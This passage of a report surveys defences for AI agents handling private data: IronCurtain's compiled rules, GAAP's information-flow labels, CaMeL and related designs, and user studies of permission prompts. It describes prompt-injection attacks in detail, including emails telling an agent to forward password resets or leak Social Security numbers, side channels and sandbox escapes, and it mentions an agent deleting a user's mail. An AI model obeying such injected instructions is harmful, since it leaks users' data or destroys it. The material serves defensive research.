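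This precision depends on the agent acting through labelled calls. Claude Code and similar agents need a command line, so IronCurtain can run them in a Docker container with no direct network connection. Provos says in Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) that these agents go through the same pipeline as the built-in one. But the engine checks only their MCP calls, not the commands they run inside the container, and some traffic leaves through other proxies. According to IronCurtain's *Changelog* (2026), version 0.9.0 added tools that let such an agent change which web domains its proxy permits. Traffic to an added domain consists of ordinary web requests, so a rule about email recipients would not apply to it.

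### From English to enforceable rules

Provos calls the user's English document a constitution. He based the approach on LEGALEASE, a language that Microsoft researchers designed for the Bing search engine's privacy rules. LEGALEASE reads almost like English but has a fixed grammar. IronCurtain accepts free English, so a model has to work out what the user means and turn it into rules before the agent starts work. The engine can then apply those rules without consulting a model.

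The project's README file describes how IronCurtain produces the rules:

1. A model labels the parts of each tool's calls by function, such as a file to read, a file to delete or an email address.
2. A compiler model translates the constitution into if-then rules. For a phrase such as "my contacts", it inserts the name of a list.
3. IronCurtain fills in the list, for example from the user's address book, and saves it in a file that the user can edit.
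4. A model writes test cases based on the constitution. IronCurtain adds some that its developers wrote by hand.
5. A verifier runs the tests through the real policy engine. A judge model examines any failures and repairs the rules, in up to two rounds. If the rules still fail, IronCurtain does not produce a policy.

One of Provos's examples covers git, a program that tracks changes to code. The constitution permits all git operations within the agent's working folder and requires approval for any others. The compiler turns this into rules that allow commands such as `git_status` and `git_commit` but require the user's approval for `git_push`, `git_pull` and any other command that contacts a remote server. This case is easy because git commands divide fairly cleanly into local and remote ones.

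The compiler writes only rules that allow a call or ask the user. It doesn't need a rule for "never delete my files", because the engine blocks deletions unless a rule permits them. If the compiler misses a prohibition, the engine still blocks the action unless an overly broad rule covers it.

### Four rules for a mailbox

Email is harder, because the right decision depends on who the recipient is and what the message contains. Provos's sample constitution lets the agent read all the user's mail and email the user's contacts without asking. The agent must ask before emailing anyone else, and must never delete anything permanently. If the compiler translates these rules literally, the engine would handle the dinner errand and the stranger's attack as follows:

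| What the agent tries to do | Decision | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mail for the friend's address | Allow | The search also finds the stranger's email |
| Look up free evenings in the calendar | Refuse | The agent cannot plan the dinner |
| Email the invitation to the friend, a contact | Allow | None |
| Email the friend at a new address | Ask | The user has to check the address |
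| Forward password resets to the stranger | Ask | The user has to notice and refuse |
| Move the original messages to the bin | Unclear | The rules forbid only permanent deletion |
| Email a tax return to the landlord, a contact | Allow | The user never asked for this |

The rules work well against a stranger who sends a hostile email. The agent can read the email, but it cannot forward password reset emails without a prompt that shows the user an unfamiliar address.

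The calendar is a problem because the constitution doesn't mention it. A user could avoid this by adding a general rule, like the one in the sample constitution on IronCurtain's homepage, that requires human approval for anything outside the agent's working folder. The engine might then request approval to use the calendar instead of blocking it. But the general rule contradicts the permission to email contacts without approval, so the compiler would have to determine which rule takes precedence.

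The rule on deletion is ambiguous too. The compiler could block the agent from moving mail to the bin, since nothing permits it, or interpret the word "permanently" as allowing it. Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the bin, so an agent that can move mail there can still cause it to be permanently deleted.

The phrase "my contacts" can refer to an outdated list or include too many people. The engine checks a saved list, so until the user refreshes it, people removed from the address book stay on it and new contacts trigger unnecessary prompts. Gmail also keeps a separate list, "Other contacts", where it automatically saves the addresses of people the user has written to. If IronCurtain includes those, the agent can freely email people such as a plumber or estate agent the user once answered.

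Some calls may not contain a recipient's address. A function for replying to a message might take only the message's ID and the text, and one for sending a saved draft might take only the draft's ID. A rule that checks addresses can't be applied to these calls, so the safe translation is to ask the user before each such call. If the compiler instead allows every reply, a hijacked agent could answer the stranger's email with the contents of the mailbox.

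### When the compiler misreads the user

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied a different system, in which a model translated companies' written policies into rules for customer-service agents. Automatic checks found structural faults in 37% of the rules it drafted for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. One rule required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else, which blocked the two lookups it needed to authenticate them. Another would have required a customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status. A frontier model did better, but 6 of its 91 draft rules checked for information that the tool did not take as input.

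IronCurtain's tests would probably catch many faults of this kind, because a rule that blocks necessary steps should fail when the verifier runs it. They are less likely to catch a rule that runs smoothly but doesn't match what the user meant, because a model writes most of the tests from the same English text as the rules. If a rule wrongly counts everyone the user has ever written to as "my contacts", and the model makes the same mistake in the tests, the rule will pass. As Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a rule that allows too much may then go unnoticed.

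According to IronCurtain's README, the compiler can misinterpret the user and the tests are not exhaustive, so users should always review the compiled rules. This is good advice for programmers, but the rules are compiled to JSON, and people who need to write them in English are the least likely to be able to check it. It would be more useful to show these users a dozen test cases with the engine's decisions, such as "reply to a stranger: allowed", and let them correct any that are wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, warns that a policy can be applied consistently and still be incorrect or incomplete, and recommends tests written by independent authors.

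Fixed rules avoid the translation problem because no model has to translate them. In November, Help Net Security's *Wirken* (2026) described an open-source gateway that lets agents read freely, asks the user the first time an agent wants to change something, and remembers the answer. It asks every time before an agent deletes something, installs software or accesses credentials. These rules are cruder than Provos's. If Wirken remembers permission to send mail in general, for example, the agent could later write to a stranger without Wirken asking the user again.

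### What an attacker can do within the rules

Even when compiled correctly, a rule that allows messages to contacts lets the agent send them anything. An attacker may be a contact, such as a former partner or a colleague, or may have taken over a contact's account. An email from the contact's account could tell the agent to reply with the user's latest tax return, and the engine would allow the reply without asking the user. IronCurtain's README lists the lack of checks on outgoing content as a known gap. Provos plans to have a model check whether outgoing messages are intelligible. This would help catch encoded data, but not a plainly written summary of the tax return.

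Yu and colleagues tested a comparable rule in a simulated bank. The rule let the agent pay only people the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the rule and in none of 288 cases with it. This is strong evidence that limits on recipients can stop theft by outsiders. But in 8 of the 288 cases, the agent sent an injected payment to a payee already in the account's history, as the rule permitted. Although the attacker gained nothing from those payments, private mail sent to the wrong contact would be a leak even if the attacker never received it.

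Users can also turn on an auto-approver, a small model that handles some of the engine's approval requests for them. It approves an action only if the user explicitly requested it in their latest message, so "push my changes to origin" can authorise a `git_push` but "go ahead" cannot. It receives little text that an attacker could influence, and it refers uncertain cases to the user. It would probably not approve forwarding password resets during a dinner errand. But if the user asks the agent to invite a friend by first name, and the stranger has the same first name, the auto-approver could mistake an email to the stranger's address for the one the user requested. It also brings back some of the unpredictability that Provos wanted to keep out of enforcement.

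The engine checks each call separately, so it cannot apply a rule such as "ask before sending anything after reading mail from a stranger". *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that can express such rules. It checks each new call against the sequence of earlier ones and can use values from them, for example to allow email only to an address that an earlier contacts lookup returned. But the language builds on regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns that few people outside programming can read. Provos has considered tracking where private data goes, but he expects this to be very difficult once a model has summarised or rearranged the data.

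Specialists in least privilege discussed another objection in *ironclaw*, a mailing-list thread that Nagra (2026) started. Rob Meijer compared designs of this kind to replacing a master key with a hundred separate keys, then handing them all to the person who could not be trusted with the master key. Alan Karp replied that each agent should have its own trusted program, which holds only that agent's keys. IronCurtain keeps the keys in a trusted program, but Meijer's objection still applies when one agent can both read strangers' mail and write to every contact. Since version 0.7.1, users have been able to divide the work between "personas", profiles that each have their own constitution and set of services. One persona could read the calendar without access to mail, if the user sets it up and remembers to choose it.

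### Why Provos settled for a light sandbox

Provos considers a V8 isolate sufficient for the built-in agent. He expects an attack to come through malicious tool calls rather than a sandbox escape, and argues that Docker would add complexity without improving security against such calls. The attack on Superhuman AI and the loss of Yue's email support his view, since neither involved a sandbox escape.

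The argument is weaker if an attacker fully hijacks the model, and IronCurtain is designed on the assumption that this can happen. The attacker may then influence the code that runs in the isolate, and according to the README, an unknown flaw in V8 could let code escape. It would then run on the user's machine, where it might bypass the policy engine.

Provos's later work, *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, suggests that such flaws are getting easier to find. It describes using IronCurtain to run agents that look for faults in software. With Anthropic's models, they found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, for about $30 to $150 per investigation. One flaw had gone unnoticed for eighteen years. V8 is a harder target than most software, and a mail assistant would not normally use millions of tokens searching for a way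 out. But an attacker could find a flaw in advance and email code that exploits it. For a mailbox full of strangers' messages, a container or microVM around the isolate would be worth the extra complexity. The README already recommends Docker mode for the strongest isolation.

### Development and evidence since the launch

IronCurtain could not handle email when Provos launched it, so his example about contacts was hypothetical. The first versions worked with files, git and the web. Version 0.9.0, released on 24 March 2026, connected IronCurtain to Google's services and enabled the compiler to recognise email addresses and message text. It also lets users choose which Google scopes to grant, so a narrow scope can back up the English rules. The homepage now lists 128 tools for Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs and Sheets.

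Provos's launch post offers no measurements of how well the design works, though it mentions two outside reviewers, Dino Dai Zovi and Michal Zalewski, who agreed with the general approach. *Why AI agents need an iron curtain*, published in March by the security company Kaspersky, called IronCurtain's practical effectiveness unproven and questioned how accurately it could translate English into rules. Kaspersky also doubted that the design could stop prompt injection, but IronCurtain aims only to limit what a model can do once it has been fooled. The agents that search for software flaws show that people can do useful work with IronCurtain, but they don't test its rules for email.

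IronCurtain's *Security Policy* counts a way to bypass the policy engine as a vulnerability, but doesn't count a hijacked model by itself. OpenClaw makes a similar distinction, but IronCurtain enforces its rules by default, so a crafted call that bypassed the contacts rule and sent email to a stranger would count as a vulnerability. The project had published no security advisories by March, but the prototype was only a month old, so this is little evidence of its security.

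Few people without technical training could currently use IronCurtain. Kaspersky says getting it to work takes serious engineering skills. Users start it from a command line, and its default policy is designed for software developers. The policy lets the agent read without asking but requires the user's approval for changes.

Provos also planned to narrow the agent's access for each task. If the user asked the agent to organise a documents folder, IronCurtain would let it list, read and move files and create folders, but not use email or the web. These permissions could never exceed what the constitution allowed. The project has since added parts of this plan for scheduled jobs. Each job has had its own constitution and rules since version 0.7.0, and since version 0.7.1 a model can write that constitution after exploring the user's files and services with read-only access. The changelog up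 to version 0.9.1, released on 25 March, lists no similar feature for ordinary requests such as the dinner invitation. In June, *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* (Provos, 2026) still described IronCurtain as running agents under a policy that the user writes.

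## GAAP: controlling where private data may go

IronCurtain's sample rules would let an agent email the user's tax return to the landlord, because they limit who can receive a message but not what it contains. Each permission in GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) covers one piece of private data and one recipient. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) introduced this research prototype in April in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* and have since revised the paper. They all work at the University of California, Los Angeles, except one, who works at Google.

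### Labels that stay with the data

An agent with permission to read a tax return and to email a friend can leak the return, even though each permission is reasonable by itself. Software can prevent this only if it still has a record of where the text came from when the agent tries to send it.

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and copies the label to anything made from it. Denning published the classic model in 1976, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes recent agent defences as extensions of that work. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that a text based on two documents may be read only by people who may read both. For example, if the user and an accountant may read the tax return, and the user and the friend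 may read the menu, an email that draws on both documents could go only to the user.

An integrity label records whether data came from a trusted source. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and a rule can stop untrusted text from triggering a payment or an email. Integrity labels are meant to prevent a hijacking from affecting the agent's actions at all, whereas confidentiality labels limit what a hijacked agent can leak.

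### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) applied this approach to agents a year before GAAP. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's idea of splitting an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later design based on CaMeL, explains the split. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted content, such as emails, but cannot give the privileged model instructions. An interpreter runs the program and labels each extracted value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

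In the dinner example, the plan would be to find the friend's address, look up free evenings and send an invitation. The stranger's email can't add a step that forwards password resets, because the privileged model never reads it. The email could still cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address instead of the friend's. But the label would show that the address came from an email, so a policy could block anything private from being sent there.

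Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings. They point out that CaMeL assumes the user's own request is harmless, though a phishing message could persuade someone to paste in a hostile one. They also describe side channels, which reveal a secret indirectly. For example, if a program fetches a web page as many times as a secret number specifies, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits, even though the program never sends it.

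### A persistent agent and short-lived helpers

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, another design that keeps most private data away from the agents that deal with outside services. A persistent agent remembers the user's details and preferences, while short-lived agents each handle one task and then shut down. A data minimiser gives each short-lived agent only the information its task requires. A firewall with fixed rules checks everything that passes between that agent and outside services, and a filter checks its answer before the persistent agent receives it.

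The agent that arranges the dinner would receive a list of free evenings, the friend's address and the menu, but not the tax return. If the menu contained a hostile instruction, the instruction should stop having any effect when that agent shuts down, provided the filter catches anything hidden in the agent's answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Averaged over the four settings, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against AgentSandbox and about 44% of the time against an undefended agent. (The paper's text gives 58.84% for the undefended agent, but in its results table that figure is the share of users' tasks the agent completed while under attack.) Without an attack, AgentSandbox completed 82% of tasks and the undefended agent 84%.

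That greatly improves security with little loss of usefulness, but the main comparison used only one style of attack. The minimiser's rules are also prompts for a model, and the system refines these prompts by trial and error to balance privacy against success at the task. If the minimiser wrongly classifies the user's passport number as necessary for a restaurant booking, the short-lived agent will receive it.

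### What GAAP trusts

GAAP assumes that an attacker may fully control the models, reading everything they receive and choosing everything they write, and may also run some or all of the services the agent uses. It is designed to guarantee that even this attacker learns only the private data that the user has agreed to share with the model's provider or with a service the attacker controls. The guarantee therefore also covers mistakes the model makes when no attacker is involved. Because GAAP treats the model's provider as an outside party too, the model can see private data only with the user's permission.

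The user has to trust GAAP's own software, the machine it runs on, and annotations, which are short descriptions of what each tool does with data. An annotation identifies the outside party that receives the data and lists which inputs the tool might later return. For example, the annotation for a food-ordering service can specify that a receipt may include the dishes but never the password.

Annotations also make GAAP's questions specific enough for users to answer. When an agent tries to email a file of reviews, GAAP asks the user about sharing `feedback.txt` with one address, instead of all their files with everyone the mail service can reach. Stanley and colleagues annotated each service in minutes, and they hope for a public library of annotations that outsiders can check.

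### From a request to a decision

GAAP stores private facts, such as a date of birth or a phone number, in a database. The model can read the names of these facts but not their values. A second database records which facts may go to which outside parties. It starts empty and fills as the user answers GAAP's questions.

Suppose the user asks the agent to email the menu on the laptop to the friend, whose address is already in the private store. GAAP would handle the request like this:

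1. The model receives the request, a list of tools and the names of the stored facts. It writes a plan with three numbered steps: read the menu, look up the friend's address and send the email.
2. GAAP runs the first two steps. It labels the menu's contents with the file's location and the address with its name in the store. The model sees neither value.
3. The third step uses the results of the first two, so the email carries both labels.
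4. GAAP checks the mail tool's annotation, which identifies the recipient's address as the outside party.
5. GAAP looks for a saved decision about sending each labelled item to that party. It finds none for the menu, so it pauses and asks whether the menu's contents may go to the friend's address. It may also ask about sharing the address itself.
6. If the user agrees, GAAP saves the answer, sends the email and records the disclosure in a log. The user can also agree just once, and can withdraw saved permissions later.

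If a hijacked model tried to attach the tax return, the email would also carry that file's label. GAAP would find no permission to send the return to the friend, so it would prompt the user. The same would happen if the recipient were the landlord.

GAAP's labels also cover decisions based on private data. If a plan takes one of two paths depending on whether the user has diabetes, every step on either path carries the diabetes label until the paths rejoin. Every step in a loop carries the label of the data that controls the loop, which deals with the page-counting trick. When the user refuses a disclosure, the plan continues with a labelled error message, so an attacker can't learn anything by seeing whether the plan stopped.

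The log lets GAAP follow data from one task to another. Stanley and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks the user in for a flight and later emails the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may include the passport number the agent gave the airline. GAAP finds the disclosure to the airline in its log and labels the confirmation accordingly, so the user does not have to remember what the agent shared.

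CaMeL fixes its whole plan in advance, whereas GAAP lets the model see some results and write a new plan, which helps when, for example, a restaurant turns out to be full. However, every call in the new plan carries the labels of all the private data that the previous plan passed to the model.

### Seven attacks and three sets of tasks

Stanley and colleagues collected 20 tasks, such as ordering food, completing a tax form and emailing feedback scores, and gave the agent 48 tools. They ran seven attacks on each task. The last column shows the number of tasks where the attack had a realistic chance of working.

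| Attack | What the hostile text tells the agent to do | Tasks at risk |
|---|---|---|
| False error | Email a list of all the user's files to "repair" a tool | 11 |
| Fake conversation | Email a private plan, as if the user had asked for it | 11 |
| Promotion | Send the user's name on a shopping service to claim a discount | 2 |
| Control flow | Make different calls depending on whether the user has diabetes | 11 |
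| Social Security leak | Begin every email with the user's Social Security number | 9 |
| Phone leak | Add the user's phone number to every tool call | 18 |
| Social Security swap | Use the Social Security number wherever a task needs a phone number | 2 |

They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to compare GAAP with three other systems: an agent with no added protection, an agent with a second model that judges every tool call, and Conseca, in which an isolated model writes rules using only trusted information. No attack succeeded against GAAP. All seven attacks succeeded on some tasks against the unprotected agent, and five of the seven succeeded on some tasks against each of the other two systems. They did not test CaMeL because its permissions have to be set in advance and it cannot protect private data in the user's prompt, where the data would have had to go for these tasks.

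Only 64 of the 140 combinations of task and attack gave the attack a realistic chance, and GAAP had no failures in those 64. That result would be limited evidence for a filter that tries to recognise hostile text, but it is more convincing for GAAP, which applies the same check to every call whatever the model has read. GAAP's code could still contain mistakes. The comparison also favours GAAP somewhat, because three of the attacks place hostile text in the user's earlier conversation, a situation GAAP was built for.

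GAAP was nearly as useful as the unprotected agent. It completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent did, while the judged agent completed one fewer and Conseca completed as many. GAAP and the unprotected agent performed about equally on AgentDojo, but GAAP did 10% worse on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks with more unexpected turns. CaMeL did worse than GAAP on AgentDojo, even with GPT-5, which suited it better than the newer model. AgentDyn reports that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks. For AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so these results do not show how often refusals would prevent an agent from finishing.

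Some failures resulted from instructions GAAP's model had written too early. In one task, a shop asked the agent to enter a one-time code and try the purchase again. The model gave up because its plan already included an instruction never to repeat the checkout.

GAAP took 188 seconds per task on average on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent. Model charges were about 51 cents per task instead of 18. A user who delegates a dinner invitation can probably wait three minutes, but may have to answer questions before the agent can finish.

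Stanley and colleagues counted the questions asked across 100 tasks, made up of the original 20 and 80 model-written variations. GAAP asked an average of 1.5 questions per task, down from 3.8 when it did not save answers. The average falls to 0.8 if the user has already allowed GAAP to share data with the model. Conseca asked only 0.2, because its model often classified disclosures as safe without asking. One task required 57 questions without saved answers and 7 with them. GAAP's averages would probably be higher in everyday use, since variations on 20 tasks reuse the same data and recipients more often than a person's errands would. The answers came from preset permissions or from the researchers, so the tests do not show whether ordinary users would recognise a bad request.

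### What the guarantee leaves out

GAAP protects private data from disclosure but does not protect the user from other harm. It would not have prevented the deletion of Summer Yue's email, because an agent can delete messages without sending private data to anyone new. If the user has let a restaurant's ordering service receive a card number, a hijacked agent could still order a hundred pizzas there.

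The guarantee does not cover private facts in the user's request, since the request goes straight to the model. Stanley and colleagues advise users to write "given my age" instead of "as a 20-year-old", so that the agent gets the date of birth from GAAP's store. But people are likely to mention an illness or a partner's name without thinking, as they would to a human assistant. An attacker who sees the requests also learns when the user made them and in what order.

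Saved permissions can become outdated. GAAP identifies a file by its location, so if a user allowed `notes.txt` to be sent to a friend and later typed a password into it, the permission would presumably still apply. GAAP's log would record the agent copying a password from GAAP's store into the file, but GAAP does not detect changes the user makes by hand.

Like IronCurtain's policy engine, GAAP needs tools with clearly defined inputs and recipients, so it suits agents that work through mail, calendar and shopping tools better than agents like OpenClaw that can write any command. The prototype runs from a command line, so few people without technical training could use it.

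### When a summary inherits every label

All these designs have trouble once a model has rewritten the data. In ordinary programs, software can track a value as instructions copy it. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that this fails for agents because information also passes through rewording, influence on the model's decisions and memories from earlier sessions. Suppose an agent reads the user's mail and then sends the friend an invitation saying that Thursday is impossible. The reason might be a hospital appointment, even though the invitation contains no words from the hospital's letter.

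The cautious solution is to give the model's output the labels of everything the model read. A summary of forty emails then carries the labels of all forty, even those that contributed nothing to it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can disappear when a model paraphrases its inputs, but that treating everything derived from untrusted content as untrusted could block much of an agent's useful work.

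Costa and colleagues measured how much this reduces the work an agent can complete. They added strict integrity rules to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o and tested it on AgentDojo. The rules stopped every attack, but even when there was no attack, they cut the share of banking tasks the agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%. Their own system, Fides, stores untrusted text where the planning model cannot see it and lets a quarantined model answer questions about it. With the rules on, Fides completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, as someone does by saying "pay this bill", and Fides treated the file as untrusted.

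When GAAP finds too many labels, it asks the user instead of blocking the action. None of its 20 tasks failed because of excess labels. But if the model has read the whole mailbox to choose an evening, every later call carries the mailbox's labels. GAAP may then ask whether private mail can go to the friend, even when the message says only "Are you free on Friday?", and the user has to work out whether the message contains anything private.

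Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call the build-up of labels "label creep". They simulated thousands of tasks without real models, and assumed that nothing ever removed a label. Dividing the work among more agents reduced label creep, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, for example by having one agent handle all the banking. This supports using separate agent spaces. However, passing everything through a central agent increased label creep, because that agent collected labels and spread them. AgentSandbox's persistent agent occupies a similar position, so combining the two designs would need care. No arrangement eliminated label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need safe ways to remove labels.

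One way, offered by Fides, is to limit how much an answer can contain. If the quarantined model can reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the friend accepts Thursday, a hostile email can't use the reply to pass on an instruction. A rule can then let the agent act on the answer, although the email could still make the answer wrong. This method doesn't work for tasks that need longer answers, such as summarizing a contract.

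Another way is to estimate which inputs affected the output. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that removed half of the unnecessary labels in one test, with a miss rate of 3.9%. None of the 34 attack calls in that test got past a rule against acting on untrusted data. However, a missed label could be the one on the hospital's letter, so GAAP would lose its guarantee if it relied on such estimates. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback in another of their ideas, which is to have a model answer some of GAAP's questions for the user.

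## What people choose when an agent asks for access

GAAP asks the user before it sends private data to anyone new, and Windows lets people choose whether an agent can use their files always, only after asking, or never. These controls protect people only if they can tell a reasonable request from a bad one. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with members of the public, using an imaginary assistant.

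### Training an imaginary assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays research participants, and excluded two for invalid responses. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, participants imagined that it was 2049 and that they were training a personal assistant called MIRA.

Participants saw requests that a person might make of an assistant, such as planning a trip. In five questions, they picked the tools and data the assistant would need. In another 20, they decided whether it could share particular pieces of data with a tool. For each piece, they could agree or refuse once, in which case the assistant would have to ask again next time, or they could choose "always share" or "never share" so that it wouldn't have to ask.

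In 5 of the 20 permission questions, the researchers included data that the tool did not need, to imitate mistakes and attacks. Every permission question included a warning that the assistant or the tool might collect wrong or unnecessary data. Participants had already answered questions about their privacy concerns, which tends to make people more cautious.

Even so, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. (The paper also gives 82.8%, which matches its results for the questions without added errors.) Always sharing can be sensible, for example when a film database asks for someone's favourite films. In entertainment requests, participants chose "always share" for an average of 55.6% of the data and "never share" for 2.9%. In finance requests, the averages were 22.2% and 16.9%.

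Answers also varied within a subject. For travel requests, participants let the assistant always share data with a calendar in 43.9% of cases, but with cloud storage in only 17.8%, because the storage held passport scans and visa records. A single permission for "travel" would suit few people.

### Granting too much and withholding too much

Wu and colleagues compared each answer with a list, made in advance, of the data each tool needed. They found that 97% of participants shared unneeded data at least once, and 90% did so for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Participants were especially likely to share data that seemed harmless but whose purpose was unclear. For example, they unnecessarily shared the name of a workplace's Slack account in 88.9% of cases.

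The opposite error is withholding data the task needs, which can leave a flight unbooked or a tax form incomplete. Participants withheld passport information 54% of the time and a child's name 65.1% of the time. Some of these refusals may have been deliberate, since people may prefer to type in a passport number themselves. The researchers also point out that a made-up name could sometimes replace the child's real one.

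No participant got every answer right, and only 18.7% were right about at least 90% of the data types. Misunderstanding explains some of these errors. Participants shared about 78% of the data they wrongly believed was necessary, but they also shared about 38% of the data they correctly judged unnecessary. A clearer explanation of what a task needs should therefore reduce oversharing considerably, but would not end it.

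Adding errors, in which the assistant asked for unnecessary data, made some participants more careful. The share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%.

### Predicting a person's answer

Wu and colleagues argue that agents need too many pieces of data for people to decide on each one, so software should learn to decide for them. In their prototype, a language model uses a person's past decisions, age range, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy to predict their next decision, with a confidence score. The prototype also uses collaborative filtering, a technique online shops use for recommendations, to predict the decision from the choices of similar people. When this second prediction has high confidence, the prototype adds it to the language model's input.

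The combined method correctly predicted 85.1% of the answers held back for testing. The test data contained 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, who had agreed to share in 69% of them, so always predicting yes would have been 69% accurate. Without any of a person's past decisions, the prototype was 66.9% accurate, slightly below that baseline. With decisions from one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

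These figures cover only "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of participants' choices. For the rest, people wanted the assistant to ask again, and the test does not show how well software could make those decisions for them.

The prototype allowed 15.2% of the disclosures that participants had refused, and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. A wrong refusal usually wastes some of the user's time or makes a booking fail, but a wrong grant can send a bank account number to a hostile tool, and nobody can take it back. Letting the prototype act only when its confidence was very high raised accuracy to 94.4%, which still leaves about one in 18 automatic decisions wrong. But that setting covered just 25.9% of decisions, so the user would have to make the rest.

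The prototype's errors also varied by topic and participant. In finance, it refused 28.3% of what participants would have shared, and in social requests it allowed 23.3% of what they would have refused. For one participant, whose choices differed sharply between topics, it was right only 49% of the time.

A more basic problem is that the prototype learns what people choose, and people often choose to share data a task does not need, so even perfect predictions would repeat that mistake. Prediction is therefore better for saving people time than for achieving least privilege, which requires software to work out what the task needs.

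### Why more prompts can mean less scrutiny

Phones posed a smaller version of this problem. Early Android phones required people to accept an app's permissions when they installed it, while phones now mostly request permission when an app first tries to use something. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on phones and browsers, which found that people paid limited attention to Android permissions and often misunderstood them, and that they paid less attention to security warnings the more of them they saw.

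Nearly every permission prompt a person sees is harmless, and approving it lets the work continue. After enough of these prompts, people start to click before they read. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal. A dangerous request looks much like the harmless ones. A phone app typically asks for a handful of permissions, whereas an agent may ask for dozens in an afternoon.

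Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which changed one prompt during a coding session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the harmless prompts reduced testers' attention to the dangerous one.

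Anthropic used these results to justify replacing permission prompts with an automated check, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. But surveys of developers have found similar results. Of the 107 practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time and a fifth said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

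Knowing the risks does not seem to make people review an agent's requests more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

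Even an attentive reader couldn't tell what some prompts would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative approvals played a part in 31 of the 290 reports it studied, and automatic approval in 80. One prompt asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness, so software that learned to predict a tired user's choices from their clicks would learn to approve nearly everything.

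### Fewer and larger decisions

People could instead set rules in advance, as they do in plain English with IronCurtain. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this method with two others in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with the trip's budget.

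One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. People in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
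| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working, and they usually approved its requests. Every private-data action in the simulation was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the requested tasks, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants felt about equally in control with all three methods.

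Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to stop people from approving actions they didn't request. People who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action, yet they were more likely to approve an unrequested one. The automated reviewer correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved nearly half of them even though these actions made up most of its prompts. The prompts described each action neutrally, and a warning that the user had not asked for it might have worked better.

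The comparison is limited because people in the rules group saw prompts only in categories where they had chosen "ask", so they may already have been more willing to approve those actions. The difference in blocking between their own rules and automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some approvals were also reasonable, since most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight.

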